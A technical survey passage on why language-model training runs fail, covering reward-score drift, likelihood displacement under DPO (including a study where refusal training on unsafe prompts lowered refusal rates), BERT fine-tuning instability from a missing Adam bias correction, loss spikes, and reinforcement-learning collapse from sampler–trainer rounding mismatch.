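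*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration of unbounded score growth. It trains on graded judgements rather than a plain choice between two responses. Its loss includes learned thresholds between the grades, so it is not plain Bradley-Terry, but scores can grow without bound under either loss. Without regularisation, the scores of both chosen and rejected responses grew to extreme values, as the paper's theory predicted. A penalty on the thresholds kept the scores bounded.

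Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, updates the labels during training. After each epoch, every label moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction. The scores for a frequently compared pair fit the data before the label has moved much, while the label for a rare pair drifts to 50% before the scores have moved. In their language-model experiments, the validation loss kept falling where ordinary training overfitted, and policies trained on the resulting reward models kept improving for longer. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The method still depends on stopping in time, because in their analysis the scores and labels settle only when every pair is tied.

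### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself and skips the separate reward model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the derivation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

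average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with Adam's β1 and β2). The best policy has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the gap. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

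L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a constant added to both cancels. But DPO computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities, so drift in both scores changes what the model writes. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with probability 0.2, and training reduces them to 0.02 and 0.0002. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, which looks like progress, but 98% of the probability is now on responses outside the comparison.

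The pressure also lasts longer than in a reward model. A pair's gradient weight falls to 0.047 only when the implied reward gap reaches 3. At β = 0.1, that gap requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow to about 10 trillion times its starting value.

### When both probabilities fall

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen responses' average log probability while the loss improves. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

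The first experiment used the simplest possible case, a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a short supervised run on the preferred tokens, each model was trained with DPO on one prompt, and this was repeated for ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall during training.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Opposing or doubtful tokens that gained |
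|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None noted |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None noted |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None noted |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens were opposites, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred one, such as lowercase "yes". When they were similar in meaning, much of the probability went to the opposite answer.

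The cause is how the model turns its hidden state into token probabilities. Each token has a vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are (1.0, 0.2) for "No", (1.2, −0.2) for "Never" and (−1.0, 0.2) for "Yes". The subtraction gives (−0.2, 0.4), and adding this to the hidden state changes the score of "No" by −0.12, "Never" by −0.32 and "Yes" by +0.28. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. This happens because the meaning that "No" and "Never" share mostly cancels in the subtraction, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

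For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If S_c and S_r are the sums of the hidden states across the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = S_c · S_r − ‖S_c‖²

Higher CHES scores should mean more displacement. This was tested by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the ranking matched the degree of displacement exactly, and the chosen responses became more likely in the low-scoring sets. Edit distance between the two responses, a measure from earlier work, did not predict displacement.

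"Unintentional Unalignment" analyzes likelihood displacement under gradient flow, which has no overshoot, batch noise or lag in Adam's averages, and finds that displacement still occurs. This is the strongest evidence here that an objective can cause a failure by itself. The theory simplifies the network by treating each hidden state as a free parameter, but the CHES experiments suggest that it keeps what matters for displacement.

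### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, they sampled two responses from the model and used a separate judge model to label each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and when both responses had the same label, they used a reward model to choose between them. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

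DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though training had no competing goal of helpfulness. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell similarly. The DPO loss also fell, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have thought the run was successful. Plotting the log probability of the chosen responses would have exposed the problem.

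Both models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability shifted to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals caused a similar drop.

Adding a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, stopped the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates well above where they started. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when the team kept more. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of models also avoided displacement, so DPO can teach refusal when the two responses in a pair differ enough.

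Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, where displacement may be mostly benign. Safety training is more at risk from displacement because a model that is already fairly safe tends to produce preference pairs in which both responses are refusals.

### Later findings on displacement

Pipano and colleagues found that displacement tends to continue once it starts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch.

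They trace this to the KL penalty. The DPO loss is also consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet, since the dataset usually has only two responses per prompt. The proof describes the best policy and doesn't show that every training run will reach it.

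Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio π/π_ref separately for each response. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its original probability, its β becomes ten times larger, which discourages a further fall. The gradient weight also shrinks much sooner than under DPO. Suppose the rejected response has fallen to 1% of its original probability and the chosen one has not changed. At the β of 0.01 used in their experiments, the weight is still 0.49 under DPO but only 0.01 under SquaredPO.

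GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with those from the starting model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

Repeated passes over the data caused the damage under DPO, as they did with reward models. SquaredPO avoided that damage but barely improved on the starting model, though Pipano and colleagues had not tuned its settings. Chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller than under DPO. Of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch.

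*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a preference pair also raised the probability of other responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, but had a negligible effect on unrelated responses. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement.

Researchers have not settled on a remedy. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for this family of methods. It also questions discarding pairs of similar responses, which may contain useful information even if training on them with the usual loss isn't safe. The paper instead looks for small changes to the model that raise the preferred response's probability and lower the other's, a requirement the DPO loss doesn't impose.

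## What causes failed supervised runs

Supervised runs offer the cleanest tests of the rival explanations because their target stays fixed. Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of failure. Some fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early Google language model, learned nothing while others with identical settings succeeded, and some large pretraining runs had loss spikes. Researchers have blamed both on the data, the shape of the loss and the optimiser.

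### 2,100 runs of one recipe

To fine-tune BERT to classify text, engineers add a small output layer with random weights and train the whole model on labelled examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this 2,100 times with BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. They varied only the order of the training examples and the new layer's initial weights, which make up 0.0006% of the model. They ran every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 orders on each of three small tasks, and every combination of 15 and 15 on a larger task.

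| Task | Training examples | Runs | Score from always guessing the commonest label | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 625 | 0.53 | 0.069 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 625 | 0.75 | 0.061 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 625 | 0 | 0.101 |
| SST (is the review positive?) | 67,000 | 225 | 0.51 | 0.0028 |

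On the three small tasks, some runs ended close to the score for guessing, which explains part of the large spread.

Initialisation and data order mattered about equally, and neither determined the result alone. On RTE, the standard deviation averaged 0.066 among runs with the same initialisation and 0.067 among runs with the same data order. Fixing either one removes less than a tenth of the variance. Most of the variance comes from the combination of the two, so a data order that makes a run fail with one initialisation is usually harmless with another.

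Some seeds seem better than others, but the significance tests overstate the evidence. Dodge and colleagues compared the best seed with the worst, and comparing the extremes of 25 equally good seeds would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Half of their eight p-values are larger than that. One initialisation ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which is better evidence. If initialisation made no difference, the chance of any seed doing that would be about 0.5%.

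### Small datasets and forgetting

Many researchers blamed a lack of data because the failures clustered on tasks with small datasets. Others blamed catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it learns a new task. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*. They counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no better than always guessing the most common label.

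To test the effect of dataset size, they cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (which normally has more than 100,000 examples) to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed. They then repeated the same 1,000 examples until each run had as many steps as a run on the full dataset. No runs failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one failed on CoLA, so the failures came from the short runs. The models were still less accurate than those trained on all the data, which shows that small datasets also limit what a model learns.

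To test forgetting, the team took three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each model could still predict missing words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at this, but restoring the original weights in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had changed in the same layers, with much less damage. Forgetting was probably a result of the failure rather than its cause. The training loss in failed runs stayed near 0.69, the loss from guessing between two labels, so the models had learned nothing that could have displaced their old knowledge.

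### A missing line in the optimiser

BERT's original training code left out Adam's bias correction, which compensates for running averages that start at zero. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, found the same omission in several widely used open-source libraries. It multiplies the length of step t by

(1 − β1ᵗ)/√(1 − β2ᵗ)

At β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, this factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12 and then declines slowly. A long warmup hides the error because the learning rate is still low when the factor is large. But warmup is usually a fixed share of the run, so a short run has a short warmup. The table applies the formula to Mosbach's settings of three epochs, a batch size of 16 and warmup over the first 10% of steps.

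| Training set | Steps in the run | Factor when the learning rate peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 190 | 6.3 |
| RTE | 470 | 4.6 |
| MRPC | 690 | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 1,600 | 2.6 |
| QNLI | 19,600 | 1.1 |

On RTE, a stated peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ was actually about 9 × 10⁻⁵. This discrepancy probably explains why small datasets seemed to cause failed runs, and why repeating the same examples helped.

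Zhang and colleagues trained with and without the correction on four small tasks, using 50 seeds. Without it, 48% of RTE runs finished below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread of results between seeds across the tasks. Average training loss was also higher without the correction, so the failed models had underfitted their data rather than memorised it.

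This is the best causal evidence on BERT, because the experiment changed the optimiser and kept the data, model and loss the same. Neither small datasets nor the shape of the loss is enough on its own to produce failures at that rate. Curvature may still play a part, though neither team measured it. The correction shortens the early steps, which would also help if the loss were too sharply curved for longer ones.

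The failing runs in the same experiments already used warmup and gradient clipping, so those safeguards weren't enough to prevent failure. Zhang and colleagues also found that mixed-precision training, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, didn't change the results, so rounding error probably didn't cause these failures.

### Vanishing gradients

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the failures to vanishing gradients. In a failed RTE run, the gradients stayed large in the top layers and almost disappeared in the lower ones. In a successful run, they were also small for the first 70 steps, but then grew to nearly 100 times those of the failed run. The team saw the same pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later models of the same type.

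The vanishing gradients could be a symptom of the failures rather than their cause, because the team observed them without changing them directly. Adam normally compensates for small gradients, but its constant ε was 10⁻⁶ in these runs, 100 times the usual default. Weights with gradients far below ε would almost stop moving, as in the early layers of Meta's 546-billion-parameter model. This would fit Mosbach's finding that most layers of the failed models barely changed late in training. Rerunning the failed seeds with a smaller ε would test this explanation.

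Plots of the loss on three tasks show failed and successful models in separate valleys with a barrier between them. The loss therefore has a bad region, and the early steps appear to determine whether a run enters it. However, each plot is a two-dimensional slice through a space with 340 million dimensions, so there may be a way around the barrier that the plots don't show.

### Longer training and the remaining spread

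Mosbach's recommended recipe restores the correction and trains for 20 epochs instead of three. The table compares it with BERT's default recipe and Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values to prevent forgetting. Each entry gives the mean score and standard deviation over 25 seeds, in percentage points.

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
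| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Mosbach's recipe | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

A small spread in scores doesn't always mean a recipe is reliable. On RTE, the default recipe's scores vary less than Mixout's because most of the default runs failed, and failed runs have similar scores.

Other changes also help, and their benefits overlap. With Adam corrected, Zhang and colleagues raised the average RTE score from 69.5 to 72.6 by giving the top layers fresh random weights, to 72.3 by training longer, and to 73.1 by doing both. Mixout and several other published remedies helped less than originally reported once this correction was made. Mixout's early success had seemed to support the forgetting explanation, but part of its benefit probably came from compensating for the uncorrected optimiser.

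In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) warns against comparing methods by varying only the seed, because this samples a narrow range of the models each method can produce. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching over a similar number of settings for most of the methods.

Accuracy varies between runs even when optimisation succeeds. Mosbach and colleagues trained ten successful RTE models to nearly zero training loss, but their accuracy on new examples had a spread of 2.7 points. That is only seven or eight of the 278 test questions, so some of the spread may be chance. A later section covers whether safety behaviour varies in the same way.

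This exact failure is mostly historical, because these experiments used models with at most a few hundred million parameters and standard versions of Adam now include the correction. The closest current parallel may be reward-model training, which also starts with a new output layer and is often short. Supervised fine-tuning of a chat model normally keeps the existing output layer.

### Batches that are harmless elsewhere

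The PaLM engineers got past loss spikes by restarting from a checkpoint before the spike and skipping the batches around it, which suggests that the data played a part. The same batches caused no spike when the model trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the data can't be the whole cause. The model's state at a checkpoint includes both the weights and Adam's running averages, and the test doesn't show which of these matters.

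This result doesn't rule out the data as a cause either. The batches may have been necessary for the spike, but skipping them also changed every later training state. A useful control would restart from the same checkpoint and train on the same batches in a different order.

Recent experiments with smaller models also indicate that the state matters. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipping batches only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the tokens with the highest loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Changing the architecture worked better. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalisation layers, which control the size of internal signals, made spikes much weaker across five pairs of runs with matching seeds and settings.

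The timing of spikes also counts against bad batches as the sole cause. If the data are well shuffled, bad batches should turn up at a steady rate, but in *K2-V2* the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of pretraining. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes could not be traced to particular examples and persisted with different ways of splitting the text into tokens. Moving the normalisation layers and lowering β2 together stopped the spikes, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

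Some teams still favour the data explanation. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports spikes when training language models on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures, and attributes them to occasional batches with large gradients. This is an interpretation, since the team didn't test those batches separately. The spikes didn't measurably worsen loss on held-out data.

Spikes can also follow a change in training settings. *COPUS* reports spikes when the batch size and learning rate rise together, and attributes them to an out-of-date second-moment estimate. But larger batches usually have smaller squared gradients, so the old estimate should be too large, which would make the steps shorter. The higher learning rate is a simpler explanation.

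### Is lower loss sharper?

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, locate the cause in the shape of the loss. According to their "lower-loss-as-sharper" hypothesis, the direction that reduces the loss can also lead into a region of higher curvature. Their example has two weights:

f(x, y) = (50x + 200)y² − x + 5

Along the valley floor, where y = 0, increasing x lowers the loss but also raises the curvature across the valley, which is 100x + 400. At a learning rate η of 0.004, y becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η = 500, which happens once x passes 1. The run then oscillates between the valley walls. When y is more than about 0.14 from zero, the gradient in x changes sign and pushes the run back towards the flatter part of the valley.

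Li and colleagues saw this pattern in small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, including an image classifier trained on 1,000 pictures. The loss rose when the sharpness was above 2/η and fell when the sharpness was below it. These runs had no batch noise and no second-moment estimate, so neither is necessary for a spike.

The hypothesis explains the rise in loss better than the recovery. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't account for how quickly the loss falls again. They suggest that a spike mostly disturbs the broad, smooth part of the learned function, which networks relearn quickly.

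### Changing β2 and predicting spikes

Bai and colleagues, who include two of the three people who proposed the hypothesis, argue that it doesn't explain spikes under Adam. Their quadratic example spikes even though its curvature is constant, so Adam can spike without the loss becoming sharper. This doesn't contradict Li's account of gradient descent. It also doesn't show how often sharpening contributes to Adam's spikes in real networks, where both the curvature and the second-moment estimate v change.

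In the most direct test in language models, Bai and colleagues lowered β2 from 0.999 to 0.9 and retrained their 10-million-parameter Transformer. It spiked less, as did the 187-million-parameter model described earlier. The data and loss function were the same at every setting, so the optimiser affects how often spikes occur.

However, changing β2 from the start also changes the path of the whole run and may lead it through flatter regions. Several seeds at each setting would strengthen the evidence, because runs with identical configurations can differ in whether they spike. Raising ε when a spike began, as Bai and colleagues did in a small network, avoids the problem of different paths because the runs with and without the change start from the same weights and surrounding loss. But a larger ε also shortens the steps, which would prevent a spike whether v was too small or the curvature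 was too high.

The spike predictor comes from approximating the change in loss after one step of gradient descent:

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

The right-hand side is positive when gᵀHg/‖g‖² exceeds 2/η, so the curvature along the gradient matters more than the highest curvature in any direction. For Adam, Bai and colleagues use the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. In a small network trained with Adam, the maximum curvature exceeded the limit at ten points, but only seven spikes occurred, each when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. In another small network, the curvature along Adam's actual update crossed the limit only after the spike had begun, because momentum takes time to respond.

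The predictor is of little use for identifying the underlying cause. It nearly restates the condition under which the next step raises the loss, and it works for plain gradient descent as well as Adam. Under Adam, the rescaled curvature can exceed the limit because the loss has become sharper or because v has shrunk. Researchers would have to record both the sharpness and v before each spike to tell these causes apart.

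Low β2 is now common in large language model training, but loss spikes still occur. The 546-billion-parameter model had severe spikes with β2 at 0.95, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reproduced them at the same value in 2026. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem.

### Rounding error late in training

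In one kind of late divergence, the run looks healthy for most of training and then steadily gets worse. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* calls this a time-bomb spike, although the loss never recovers. It depends on both the optimiser and the computer's arithmetic.

The problem starts in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The gradients for this layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent can't move the average of the tokens' output vectors. Adam divides the gradients for common and rare tokens by different amounts, so its updates no longer sum to zero and the average can drift. This drift can make the logits large, and at low precision the differences between large logits are less accurate, as with the drifting reward scores described earlier. In exact arithmetic the drift would be harmless, because adding the same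 number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In 28-million-parameter models trained at a very high learning rate, this failure required both Adam's drift and rounding error. Lower precision in the output layer made the failure come sooner. With 32-bit precision, the logits still grew, but training remained stable. Switching only the output layer from Adam to SGD with momentum also prevented the failure, even at lower precision, because it nearly stopped the logits from growing.

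These runs used far more data than usual for their size. Most fine-tuning runs are much shorter, so this failure is probably less common in them.

### An experiment to separate the causes

For other spikes, the most informative test would start from a saved state shortly before a spike, including both the weights and Adam's averages. Engineers would first confirm that the original batches reproduce the spike, then run several branches from the same point:

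- With different batches, to test whether the data matter.
- With v recalculated from many fresh gradients and the learning rate adjusted to keep the overall step length the same, to test whether v was out of date.
- With the original v and a lower learning rate, to test whether shorter steps are enough.
- With 32-bit arithmetic, to test for rounding error.

If recalculating v prevents the spike at the same step length, the old estimate caused it. If the spike remains and only shorter steps prevent it, high curvature is the more likely cause. The test would need many spikes, since they may not all have the same cause. In fine-tuning, an equivalent test would measure critical sharpness during the first 50 steps of BERT runs with and without bias correction, using the same seeds. This would show whether the failed runs are those whose early steps exceed the curvature limit.

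## What causes reinforcement-learning collapse

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a bad update can leave little useful data for the next one. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and generates 16 responses to it per step. The chance that at least one response is correct is 81%. If a bad update lowers the success rate to 1%, that chance falls to 15%, and most steps produce no correct response to learn from.

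This loop explains how a small error can grow, but not where the error comes from. Researchers have blamed rounding error, steps that are too large, and the training objective. Most of their experiments use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't involve errors from a learned reward model.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to maximise J, the average reward R of the responses y that the policy π writes. Its gradient is

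∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E is an average over the policy's own responses. The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns a sum over every possible response into an average over sampled ones. Since log π(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, every token gets the reward of the whole response as its weight. The estimate is only right if the responses come from the same policy whose gradient the software computes.

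Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. The difference is called the advantage, A. GRPO takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct responses, including those in any poor steps.

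### Clipping and stale rollouts

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, takes one step on each batch of rollouts and discards it. Because rollouts are slow to generate, PPO and GRPO usually take several steps per batch. After the first step the rollouts are stale, since they come from an older policy, π_old. The probability ratio measures how far each token has moved since then:

r = π(token) / π_old(token)

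PPO and GRPO maximise the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response that started at a probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the gradient once it passes 0.60. A token that started at 0.01 stops at 0.012, so rare tokens have little room to grow. Many runs raise the upper limit to 1.28 for this reason. If an update moves a token in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps its gradient active so that later steps can correct it.

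Clipping doesn't strictly cap the change in a token's probability, because updates for other tokens can still change it. Large systems often generate rollouts while training continues, which makes the rollouts even staler.

### One token, two probabilities

Developers usually run the policy in two different programs. A sampling engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts quickly, and a training framework such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they give the same token different probabilities because they perform operations in different orders and computers round after each one. For example, in bfloat16 (BF16), the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each 1 is rounded away, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order can change even within one program, depending on how many responses it processes at once.

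*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch from Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the sampler produced "that", while the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in both programs. In training runs with a smaller model, however, the largest gaps in log probability were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

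Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences between sampling and training. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert and change the output far more than the rounding alone would. Routing replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, records the sampler's choice of experts and reuses it during training. This removes the routing mismatch but leaves the ordinary rounding differences.

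Rounding errors can also change the log probabilities of rare tokens more than those of common ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* that if rounding changes each token's raw score by at most e, the log probability of a token with probability p changes by at most about 2e(1 − p). With e = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with 99% probability and 0.0198 for one with 1% probability.

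The sampler also tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rare tokens that end up in the rollouts, because it picks a token more often when rounding has raised that token's probability. Suppose a token's probability is 1% in the training software, and rounding makes it either 0.5% or 1.5% in the sampler, equally often. Three quarters of the times the sampler picks this token, its probability in the sampler will have been 1.5%.

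As a remedy, Li and colleagues remove every token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the top token's, and report stable training on mathematics. The bound doesn't fully explain why this works, since it's almost the same for a token with a probability of 1% as for one with a probability of one in a million.

### Importance weights and their price

If the sampler's version of the policy, μ, writes the responses, the plain gradient averages over the wrong distribution. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each response's gradient by

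ρ = π(y) / μ(y)

If each response is weighted by its probability under the training policy divided by its probability under the sampler, a response that the sampler generates twice as often as the training policy counts half as much. With exact weights, the gradient is correct on average.

The weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small gaps compound. If the ratios vary independently by about 1% per token, 1,000 weighted 8,000-token responses carry about as much information as 450 equally weighted ones. At 3%, they carry less information than a single response.

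Weighting each token by its own ratio is much less noisy, but it doesn't correct for earlier tokens also coming from the wrong distribution, so the gradient stays biased. Engineers can also limit the weights by truncating large ones to a ceiling or masking them (setting them to zero). Both methods reduce the noise but add some bias. The table shows the effect of a ceiling of 2.

| Correction | Weight when ρ = 1.5 | Weight when ρ = 5 |
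|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance weight | 1.5 | 5 |
| Truncated | 1.5 | 2 |
| Masked | 1.5 | 0 |

Mismatch also makes the ratio in PPO and GRPO ambiguous, because π_old can come from either the sampler or the training software. In recomputation, the training software evaluates the old policy again, while bypass uses the probability that the sampler reported. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, and the training software gave it 0.25 before the update and gives it 0.26 now. The ratio is 1.04 under recomputation, which leaves out the mismatch, and 1.30 under bypass, which counts the mismatch as if the policy had already changed.

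### Evidence for rounding error

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine that removes the mismatch instead of correcting for it. VeXact uses the same model code as the training framework and keeps the order of operations the same for every batch size, so its log probabilities match the training framework's to the last bit, though this makes it somewhat slower.

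The main comparison trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using REINFORCE. It used neither repeated steps on one batch nor clipping, so these could not confound the result. On vLLM, the run improved at first but began to fail after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

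The runs differed only in their sampling software, so this comparison is the best causal evidence in the debate. The 30-billion-parameter comparison used only one seed, but the team found the same pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and in GRPO runs with three seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model.

In the main GRPO comparison, the matched run held a training reward of about 0.93. With recomputation on vLLM, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

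According to the team, the bypass fails because the gradient is still computed from the training software's probabilities, so an update can improve those without improving the sampler's output. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so some probabilities should move the wrong way even in exact arithmetic.

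Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduce the mismatch by using FP16 instead of BF16. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and has only 7 fraction bits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. FP16 has 10 fraction bits, so its next number is 1.00098. However, FP16's largest value is only about 65,000, and small gradients can round to zero. Engineers prevent this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. In a test without training, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16.

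Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should get close to 100% on these problems. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, a plain importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99%. Training was also more stable in FP16 than in BF16 with LoRA, a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

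Switching formats makes the gradients more precise and reduces the mismatch, so either change could have helped. In a further experiment, the team kept training in BF16 and raised only the sampler to 32-bit precision. The run stayed stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. The training arithmetic was the same as in the failed runs, which suggests that the mismatch caused the failures.

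### Evidence for step size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, agree that mismatch accompanies collapse but argue that it isn't a fixed property of the software. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Around step 300, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, with the same software and number format, the mismatch stayed low.

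The slower run needs a longer test than the faster one because, if collapse depended only on the distance travelled, a learning rate ten times lower would delay it from step 300 to about step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that the slow run wasn't just a delayed copy of the fast one, because its progress was uneven and surged at around step 1,500.

Their theoretical argument starts from a standard bound on the improvement from one step. If b is the bias of the gradient, V its variance and L a limit on the curvature, then the expected gain in J is at least

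η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖² + η(1 − Lη)(∇J · b) − ½Lη²(V + ‖b‖²)

Halving a small learning rate η roughly halves the first term, the real progress, and cuts the last term, the noise penalty, to a quarter. A lower rate therefore helps when gradients are noisy, but the middle term, the bias, shrinks only as fast as the progress does. If the bias points against the true gradient and outweighs it, no learning rate fixes the update, and a lower rate can help only by keeping the weights away from regions where the bias is large.

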